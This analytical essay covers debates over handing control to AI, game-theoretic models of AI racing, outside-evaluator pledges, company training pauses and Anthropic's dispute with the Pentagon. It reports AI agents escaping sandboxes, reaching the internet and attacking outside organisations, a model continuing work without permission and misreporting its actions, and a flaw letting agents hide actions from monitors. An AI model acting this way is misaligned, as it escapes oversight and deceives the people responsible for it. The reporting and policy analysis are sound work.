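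Amodei replied within hours, writing that people should never sacrifice "legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). His full post, which appears on thezvi, compares rule by AI to autocracy. Advocates of autocracy have claimed since ancient Greece that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. Amodei doubts this, but says that even if it were true it would not justify autocracy, and that the same applies to government by AI. He adds that he has defended many unpopular views in public and would defend government by AI too if he believed in it.

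Because the argument rests on legitimacy, it would apply even to an AI system that governed better than any parliament, but it does not settle what a democracy may delegate. Elected governments already leave interest rates to central banks, and voters might one day choose to leave them to an AI system instead. If later voters could easily reverse that choice, it would have much of the legitimacy Amodei asks for. Permanent delegation would be much harder to defend, because it would bind people who never agreed to it.

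Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Axios stood by its reporting. Both sides can be partly right, because the Axios headline refers to "free will" while the article mostly describes a surrender of "some decision-making power". Amodei rejects the idea of surrendering free will but partly accepts the surrender of decision-making power. Mowshowitz calls the article's framing uncharitable, since anyone who uses an AI coding assistant already lets it make some decisions.

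Amodei distinguishes governing from automating particular tasks, and he has mixed views on automating those tasks. He would consider slowing or stopping some uses of AI to give workers time to adapt. He also wants caution in using AI for alignment research, because people may not be able to trust its work. And he might limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human work. Anthropic said in early November that it did not expect that its AI model, Claude, could safely build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision or understanding.

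Ball's argument makes the distinction hard to maintain, because a handover could consist entirely of automated tasks. A city might let AI choose which buildings to inspect, which benefit claims to investigate and which roads to repair. Each choice looks like a task, but together they make up a large part of governing the city. The elected council would still meet but would have little left to decide. Amodei acknowledges countless hard cases and does not want a single decision-maker to settle them all, but a council could not tell from the distinction alone when it had automated too much.

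Amodei also accused unnamed rival executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying they repeat slogans about human control and agency without changing their products. Constantin (2026) reported in *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* that Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with him about the slogans. But Amodei had commercial reasons to deny the story. Anthropic had gone public the week before, and its shares fell below their first-day price on the day he replied. Some AI leaders also fear that talk of a handover is feeding a public backlash against the technology. Because executives have so much to gain from sounding loyal to humanity, their commitments are more informative than their stated values.

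### What other AI leaders and researchers would do

Castro reports that Sam Altman called a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea" at a *New York Times* conference in November. She notes that this closely resembles Amodei's stated position. Altman has since backed a limit on how far AI may exceed people, which would slow a handover if developers adopted it. A company could still hand its decisions to a system within the limit.

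Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. Two days earlier, an Anthropic mathematician had announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis made with Claude's help. Wang finds it hard to imagine people controlling unconstrained self-improvement, or a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are in every field. He criticised others in the industry for treating superintelligence as inevitable and safety as the only open question, and said the whole industry would probably have to leave its "default path".

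The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* points out that Wang did not say whether Meta was on that path too. Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, noted that Wang had not offered to slow Meta down or asked the government to intervene. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes Fithian's proposal to stop training new frontier models immediately and negotiate a deal with China.

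Wang added the next day that Meta had delayed the launch of its Muse model for months over safety. He also said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had called on every company to devote the vast majority of its computing power to serving customers instead of AI self-improvement, according to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026). The delay presumably cost Meta money. Zuckerberg's proposal could become a real commitment if companies agreed on a percentage and let outsiders check it, but it would only limit self-improvement and wouldn't restrain customers who hand their own decisions to AI.

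Suleyman's main concern is containment, which he defines as the ability to set boundaries on an AI system, restrict its agency and enforce those limits. He argued in January that containment has to come before alignment, because "you can't steer something you can't control", and that alignment without enforceable limits is "asking nicely". NDTV Profit's *You Can't Steer Something You Can't Control, Says Microsoft AI CEO* (2026) reports that he prefers systems with superhuman ability in one domain, such as medical diagnosis, to general systems that set their own objectives.

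Containment would stop an AI system from taking power, but its owners could still choose to give it power by widening its boundaries. Limiting each system to one domain would help more, because people would have to coordinate the systems. But a company could buy separate systems for contracts, logistics and investment and let a fourth coordinate them, so a rule about domains would also have to cover combinations of systems.

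Two alignment researchers also oppose a handover, as Mowshowitz reports on thezvi. Jan Leike, who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024, disavows the consensus that Ball describes, which is some evidence against attributing it to Anthropic's staff as a whole. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who has worked on alignment at OpenAI, proposes that people keep control by using AI to monitor other AI. Aligned systems would stay far enough ahead of misaligned ones to prevent them from becoming able to endanger the world. Barak expects people to lose control quickly on the present path. His plan needs a cap on the rate of progress, and Mowshowitz says Barak does not know a good way to set or impose one.

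Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, wants governments to find out how far a handover has already gone. It asks for reports on how much of their AI development work companies have automated. These reports could help governments notice a handover while they could still reverse it. The results would depend heavily on what companies counted as human work. For example, if an engineer approved a thousand AI-written changes without reading them, the company could truthfully report that a person had approved every change.

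Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and was recently head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, would slow AI development now, before governments and companies have everything they need to control it. He puts the chance that AI systems seize power at about 50% if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, describe a programme of transparency, shared safety standards and international coordination that would let society slow development more sharply later. Christiano mainly fears that AI will take control against people's wishes, while Ball mainly fears that people will hand control to AI. Slower development would give people more time to prevent either outcome.

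### The case for not building superintelligence

Mowshowitz would rather nobody built superintelligence, because he finds no acceptable plan for humans to stay in charge of it. He argues on thezvi that AI leaders know a handover to AI is deeply unwanted but have nothing better to offer, so they talk about democracy and hope a solution turns up. He says the other proposals he knows of would either lead to something worse than a handover or be too unstable to last.

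Barak's proposal shows why he might be right. It works only while aligned systems stay ahead and progress stays under a cap, and each company would gain by exceeding the cap a little. People would have to maintain the arrangement year after year, with more at stake each time. A ban is unstable for the same reason, since a single secret project could end it. However, inspectors might find it easier to tell whether a company is training a forbidden system than whether people are really directing a system already in use.

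*Obsolete* argues that nobody asked the public whether to build such AI. Amodei says he wants democratic control of AI, and *Obsolete* asks him whether any country's citizens would vote to build a technology meant to replace their labour, or would approve recursive self-improvement in a referendum. Anthropic once helped consult about 1,000 Americans on the principles that guide Claude, but the company decided whether and how to use their answers, and the consultation did not cover whether such systems should exist.

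When a CBS interviewer asked Amodei whether he would give up AI technology to the government, he said he would to "the right combination of governments", but then said he did not know about handing it over and suggested joint oversight that would take years to arrange. One writer concludes that Amodei would never accept a fully subordinate position, and compares him to an entrepreneur who invented nuclear weapons and was merely open to governments having a say. Amodei reasonably worries that a single government could abuse AI as easily as a single company could. But he also thinks powerful AI could arrive as soon as next year, so oversight that takes years to arrange could easily come too late.

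A poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, gives partial evidence of what the public would choose. It found that 64% of Americans thought no one should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and only 5% supported the current unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That overstates the result, because a person can dislike unregulated development without opposing a race. Some of the 64% might vote for superintelligence once scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable.

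The institute published the poll in October 2025 alongside a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed "safely and controllably", and "strong public buy-in". The first signatories included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who also signed, said the proposal was not a ban in the usual sense, only a requirement for adequate safety measures.

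The demand for public support is the part that addresses handing decisions to AI. Even if every scientist agreed that a system was controllable, its owners could still let it run their companies. If citizens had to agree first, they could ask what would happen to their jobs and influence before any company made that choice. But their agreement would not protect them afterwards unless it came with conditions on how companies could use the system.

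In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Common Dreams reports that the bill would prohibit developing and deploying superintelligent systems, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules existed, and create a cabinet-level agency to oversee the technology. It would bind every developer under American jurisdiction at once, so none would lose ground to a domestic rival by obeying.

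### Whether competition forces a handover

People inside the industry say competition already pushes AI companies to rely on their own systems. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon wrote, in a comment quoted on thezvi, that betting on the future of machines had been the best predictor of an organisation's success for a few decades or more, and that organisations end up "giving more of oneself to it" whatever their original goal. The writer Ruxandra Teslo says some people building AI want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own. These are impressions, and AI companies are unusually likely to trust AI, but both fit Ball's account. Teslo's remark also suggests that some developers would welcome a rule that applied to everyone.

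Such a rule could work because a cost puts a company at a competitive disadvantage only if its rivals avoid it. Competition therefore forces companies to hand decisions to AI only where the law allows them to. Suppose that human review adds $5 to every $100 of a freight company's costs. A company that pays for review voluntarily can lose customers to cheaper rivals. If the law makes every company pay, prices may rise by about $5, but no company gains by dropping the review unless it breaks the law. Fire regulations and limits on working hours also raise costs, and they do not bankrupt the companies that obey them.

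Some laws already reserve a role for people. Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, requires every company director to be a natural person. That rule would not prevent Ball's scenario, because directors could approve whatever an AI system recommended. A stricter law might require a person to approve every decision, but a manager approving 10,000 decisions in an eight-hour day would have less than three seconds for each.

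Legislators would do better to reserve fewer decisions, such as large investments, dismissals and any change to the AI system's own powers. They could require the people making them to have enough time and a source of advice independent of the system. An inspector could then check the record, and would have good reason to suspect that a board was not really deciding anything if it had accepted every one of several thousand recommendations. The law would still leave most routine work to AI, as Amodei wants.

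Keeping such a law would become more expensive as AI improved. If unsupervised companies could save $20 on every $100 instead of $5, owners could gain four times as much by cheating, and consumers would be giving up more for human control. Voters might decide that the price was too high. A foreign company not bound by such a law could also undercut domestic ones. A government could require companies that sell in its market to follow the same rule, but it could not use market access to make a foreign army keep people in command.

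Governments would also have to apply the law to themselves, and Ball's August argument implies that this may be the hardest part. A state that no longer needed many soldiers, officials or taxpayers would have less reason to listen to people who wanted to keep human judgement in its decisions. Citizens have the best chance of winning such a law while the state still depends on their work, before most of them see a need for it.

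## Whether AI companies keep their own rules under competition

A law can impose the burden of caution on every company at once, but most of the rules that restrain frontier developers today are ones they wrote for themselves. Each developer can rewrite its own rules when a rival gets close.

### Two companies and a race

Suppose two equally capable companies must each decide whether to build their next model cautiously or to race. The invented scores below cover everything a company cares about, from profit to its own survival.

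| | The rival is cautious | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The company is cautious | 8 | 1 |
| The company races | 10 | 3 |

If its rival is cautious, a company gets 10 by racing and 8 by being cautious. If its rival races, it gets 3 by racing and 1 by being cautious. Racing is better by 2 in both cases, so both companies race and get 3 each, although both would prefer the 8 they would get if both were cautious. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises alone don't solve it, because a company that fully believes its rival's promise to be cautious still does better by racing.

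An expected penalty above 2 removes the incentive to race, because each company then does better by being cautious, whatever its rival does. A penalty of 5 is enough if the regulator catches more than 40% of the companies that race, because 40% of 5 is 2. The real gain from racing may be far larger than in this example. Karpf notes that Anthropic has talked of a market worth $30 trillion.

Now suppose that racing alone pays 6 instead of 10, perhaps because customers leave a reckless company, injured parties sue it or its own systems damage it. A company with a cautious rival now prefers caution, by 8 to 6. One with a racing rival still prefers to race, by 3 to 1. If q is the probability that the rival is cautious, the average payoffs are:

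caution: 8q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 7q

racing: 6q + 3(1 − q) = 3 + 3q

The two options are equally good when q, the probability that the other company is cautious, is 0.5. Above that, caution is the better choice. Game theorists call this an assurance game. No regulator has to punish anyone, but each company needs good reason to think the other is at least 50% likely to be cautious.

Companies can also keep each other cautious in a prisoner's dilemma if they expect to play it repeatedly. A company that races alone gains an extra 2 in that round, but if its rival responds by racing in every later round, the company gets 3 instead of 8 in each of them. With these payoffs, caution is worthwhile if the chance of another round is always at least two in seven, or about 29%. This works only if the rival notices the racing, and a company that expects superintelligence to settle the contest may not care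 about later rounds.

Amodei's "Race to the Top" amounts to a claim that the market rewards caution. In his November essay, he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices persuaded them to join. He says that after a few recruits do this, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz, writing on thezvi, likes the effect but worries that candidates may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. Amodei concedes that the method works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

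### What rivals know about each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race in which each team has a randomly drawn level of skill and chooses any safety level s from 0 to 1. The team with the highest value of skill minus s builds the AI first, and its s is the probability that no disaster follows. A team scores 1 if it builds a safe AI, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 after a disaster. Here e stands for enmity, and at e = 1 a team thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

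Suppose every team's skill is public and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. The second team could overtake by cutting its safety to just below s − Δ, which would earn it about s − Δ on average. Letting the leader win earns it (1 − e)s. The leader therefore has to keep its own safety low enough that overtaking isn't worth the risk, and the most it can afford is:

s = Δ / e

If the lead is larger than e, the leader can choose complete safety and still win. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader builds an AI with a 70% chance of causing disaster. With e = 0.5 and the same lead, the chance is 40%.

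If no team knows its own skill or anyone else's, the teams must choose how much safety to maintain without knowing how close the race is. For two teams with enmity e = 1 and skill anywhere between 0 and 1, the equilibrium safety level is 0.5, which means a 50% chance of disaster. When skill is public, average safety equals the average lead, which is one third, so the chance of disaster rises to about 67%. Making skill public improves safety only when the leader is more than 0.5 ahead, which happens a quarter of the time. Otherwise the teams learn that they are close and reduce safety below 0.5. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also find that more teams and more enmity can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill.

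The actual race seems close. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei thinks that only a few months usually separate the American frontier developers, and that Chinese systems seldom trail them by more than a year. The model therefore gives a reason to worry about proposals for developers to publish their progress, as OpenAI did with its perplexity scores.

In September, Anthropic proposed measurements that any leading developer could regularly publish to show governments and the public how fast AI was advancing inside the companies, and it published its own results. Reporter.gr's *Ο Claude «ηγείται» πλέον στο 26% των εργασιών έρευνας και ανάπτυξης* reports that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work under human supervision, up from almost none in February. Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering,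 and it had recently devoted about 6% of its research computing to safety.

The teams in the model learn how skilled their rivals are but never see how cautious they are, and the model includes no government that could act on what it learns. A rival can learn from Anthropic's 26% figure how far along the company is, which could encourage racing. The 6% figure is about caution. In an assurance game, a higher figure would make rivals more willing to be cautious, but a rival that had hoped for 20% might conclude from 6% that Anthropic was racing. Companies could reduce the danger by publishing how much effort they put into safety and giving measures of progress only to a regulator or an independent evaluator.

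### OpenAI's board and Anthropic's pledge

OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They ran a non-profit that controlled the company and owed its duty to humanity, not to investors, and they had the legal power to remove him. But more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered them jobs. Within five days OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

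The dispute was probably not about safety. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the events for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. The case is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI broke a safety rule to stay ahead. It is better evidence of the limits of a board's power, because the directors had full legal authority and still lost to employees who could work elsewhere. A board that ordered a long halt in training could face the same threat of employees leaving if rival companies were still hiring.

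Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, required stronger safeguards as models became more capable and committed the company to pause if it could not provide them. Anthropic abandoned this commitment, its strictest rule, without a revolt when version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

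The company argued mainly that pausing while others continued would let the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. It also said that governments had been slow to act, that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that one company could not achieve some of the strictest safeguards alone. It replaced the pledge with a promise to publish safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

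In the example, Anthropic was refusing to be the only cautious company, which gets a payoff of 1. That is a serious argument, but Anthropic already had rivals when it made the pledge in 2023. If a promise to pause lapses whenever competitors are close, it lapses just when keeping it would put the company at a disadvantage. Anthropic did not break its rule, because it openly changed the rule first, but anyone who had relied on the pledge still lost it.

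### Amodei's three steps

Less than seven months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. He gave two reasons: AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He thought the 2023 call for a pause had made little sense because models were then too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. But he believed current models were worth studying, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

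In the first of his three steps, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's. The evaluators could then check whether the developer keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in a similar way. Anthropic committed to this step immediately, without waiting for other companies.

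The second step is for developers in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits on unchecked AI progress. 24 Chasa's *Развитието на най-мощните модели с изкуствен интелект трябва да се забави* reports that Amodei expects competition law to obstruct some of this cooperation, so governments would have to help. Because legislation takes time, he wants companies to start setting standards voluntarily, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The third step is for democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

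In an assurance game, evaluators at every company could give the others the information they need to cooperate. If OpenAI could read a credible report that Anthropic was keeping its rules, and vice versa, each would have more reason to be cautious. In a prisoner's dilemma, the reports would not be enough, because someone would also have to punish companies that broke their rules.

Altman promptly agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk, who leads the AI company xAI, wrote "Dario is right". But he added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding a model protects the public from misuse, but the developer can still use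 it to build the next one.

### How the companies carried out the evaluator pledge

Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture as its evaluator, with Accenture's AI business Faculty leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic would fund the work directly and already ran a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

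The companies then negotiated over who would control the evaluators' reports. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". Yet two people quoted in The Indian Express's *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* said that both companies wanted strict editorial control as late as 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic said that the description did not fit all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

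By 15 October Anthropic had agreed to better terms with METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly challenge, but it cannot veto METR's findings. Other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

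OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

- Apollo Research has a team of six for four months to investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date.
- Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
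- Goodfire studies the internal workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

The assessors have much less access than an employee would. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to staff and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee contacts Apollo without OpenAI's approval, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

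*OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI can also approve the individual members of the assessors' teams. Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI. Apollo has some protection. OpenAI cannot demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, and if OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can report the refusal.

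Mowshowitz's more basic objection, on thezvi, is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Amodei had made this check the evaluators' main job, and without it a rival learns little about whether OpenAI is keeping its rules. OpenAI described the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's September pledge.

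OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers in October, saying they had broken its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. The company disputes his account. Whoever is right, employees who saw the dismissals may hesitate to tell an evaluator about a broken rule.

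Even limited access has produced useful findings. In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

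Evaluators also need time. Mother Jones reports that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Those agents often missed key details or were overconfident. A company could therefore give evaluators generous access and still overwhelm them.

Anthropic has largely kept its pledge as far as METR is concerned, while OpenAI has so far kept a much weaker version of what Altman promised. Mowshowitz suggests on thezvi that the shortfall need not reflect bad faith, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to hide, which makes employee-like access expensive and annoying. Closer competition makes those secrets more valuable, so evaluators may find access hardest to get when they most need it.

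### The pauses and the shelved model

Both companies also delayed some of their own work in 2026.

| Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning aimed at deployment | Two weeks in August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk environments for reinforcement learning | Several weeks in the summer |
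| OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days, from 20 September |
| OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved in late September |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until it is better at flagging misuse |

OpenAI and Anthropic both acted after their agents attacked outside organisations during tests. OpenAI described its August measures in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), and also said there that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations.

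OpenAI paused frontier model training after a research model got around a restriction on internet access on 20 September and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents exploited previously unknown software flaws to escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training on 1 October.

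OpenAI announced the resumption on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. It had promised to wait until it was confident in its additional safeguards, and it decided for itself when that condition was met. A competitor that had agreed to pause for as long as OpenAI did would have needed a faster and more independent source of information than OpenAI's announcement.

OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed internal tests. It had continued projects without asking permission and did not always accurately disclose what it had done, and OpenAI judged it more deceptive than its predecessor. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). OpenAI gave up a major launch just before its annual developer conference. But it still had GPT-6 Astra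 to sell, and customers would have had commercial reasons to dislike an assistant that misreported its work.

Anthropic's delay is more surprising because, according to Freedom Bunker, no safety or security incident triggered it. The company wanted time to improve the next model's alignment and to protect its trained parameters from theft. It will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. If the gap between the leading American companies is three months, six weeks is nearly half of it, while OpenAI's 11 days were about an eighth. Anthropic may lose less ground than this suggests, since it can improve its existing models and prepare for the training run while it waits.

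Anthropic also bars a newly trained model that advances the frontier from doing research on more capable successors for its first 14 days, though the model may do safety research. This restricts the internal work that Musk expected to continue. Amodei wants Congress to require a period of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, finds the 14-day wait Amodei offers absurdly short. Amodei's first essay had reminded him of a driver near the edge of the Grand Canyon in thick fog who proposes to slow from 90 km/h to 50 when he ought to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) says the new offer is more like slowing to 85. He supposes that six more generations of Claude will come before AI reaches a critical level. Waiting 14 days for each would add 84 days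 in total, while the statutory period Amodei proposes would add 360 to 540.

### Meta, Google and the releases that continued

Mark Zuckerberg did not join the call for a common slowdown. In mid-September he implied that the industry did not need one and pointed to Meta's decision to delay its Muse model, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He prefers each company to decide for itself when caution is necessary. That gives rivals little assurance, because they cannot know in advance when Meta will be cautious.

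Google kept releasing models. It released four frontier models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, and Google says the last one ranks first on an index of coding agents. In September, Google's Logan Kilpatrick said the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", the development Amodei most wants to slow.

The companies that called for restraint kept competing. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's first essay, and OpenAI was extending access to GPT-6 Astra that month. Neither move broke a promise, because Amodei had said explicitly that pacing did not mean halting progress. "Pacing" is loose enough that a company can call for it and release a stronger model in the same month without contradicting itself.

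Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, argues that rules for frontier developers would favour established companies with many lawyers and keep newcomers out. If so, Anthropic's support for regulation could be part of its effort to beat its competitors. A paused training run is harder to explain that way, because it delays the company whether or not Congress passes a law.

### Which game the companies are playing

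If racing were always the better choice, no company would hold back alone unless it feared a penalty. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back while Google kept releasing models, so the prisoner's dilemma cannot be the whole explanation. Neither company waited until it was confident that its rivals would be cautious before holding back, although the assurance game with these numbers would require that confidence. OpenAI's leaders say they do not know whether other developers follow comparable standards.

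The most likely explanation is that short periods of caution have benefits that offset part of their cost to the company. A company that cannot contain its own agents risks lawsuits and damage to its systems and customers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents. The suit came too late to cause the earlier pauses, but OpenAI could have foreseen legal trouble after the Hugging Face attack. One morning's trading is also weak evidence that investors did not punish restraint. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after it announced the training delay and the waiting period.

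For delays of days or weeks, the record is closer to the assurance game, in which racing alone has little appeal. For longer delays, it looks more like the prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause because rivals might overtake it, and neither company has stopped frontier training for months at a time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that no one should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

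Nearly all the evidence of restraint comes from the companies themselves. They announced the pauses, described their scope and decided when to end them. Regulators were investigating them and Anthropic was selling shares to the public, so they also had reasons to publicise their caution. To confirm the September pause, an outsider would have needed records of how OpenAI was using all its computers, including any it had not mentioned.

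The difference between Anthropic's two waiting periods is a rough measure of how much competition matters. The company accepts a 14-day wait on its own but asks for 60 to 90 days if the law also binds its American rivals. The wait it accepts alone is about a sixth to a quarter as long as the one it says everyone should accept.

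## Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

A government can also press a developer to remove limits. In the autumn of 2025 the US defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to let it use Claude for every lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to permit two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Two federal courts have since reached opposite results under different statutes, and the litigation continues.

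### The two uses

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. She also wrote that the Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 had awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

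Anthropic's usage policy for the department was looser than its commercial one. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it had always excluded the two disputed uses. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical way to enforce the policy, so the department could have broken the agreement with little risk that Anthropic would find out.

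When the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new military platform, the department asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". On 9 January Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, required such a clause in every department contract to buy AI. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.

On 26 February, Amodei (2026) defended Anthropic's objections to fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. His objection to fully autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without human involvement, was mainly technical. He thought they might one day be critical to national defence, but considered current AI too unreliable to power them. His objection to mass domestic surveillance concerned law and democracy. The American government can already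 buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. One such record reveals little, but AI could combine many into a picture of anyone's life. Amodei argued that such surveillance was legal only because the law had not caught up with AI.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, thought Anthropic was claiming a role in military operations. By his account, its leaders said on 4 December that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either limit. Offering exceptions was a concession, but an officer in the middle of an operation could hardly wait for a supplier's approval. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in one operation. He identified nothing the company had done to stop it, and Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object.

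### The response of 27 February

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept the clause. If he refused, the department would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets it exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. It would also stop other agencies and military contractors from working with the company. Alternatively, Hegseth might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger to national security, while the second implied Claude was essential to it.

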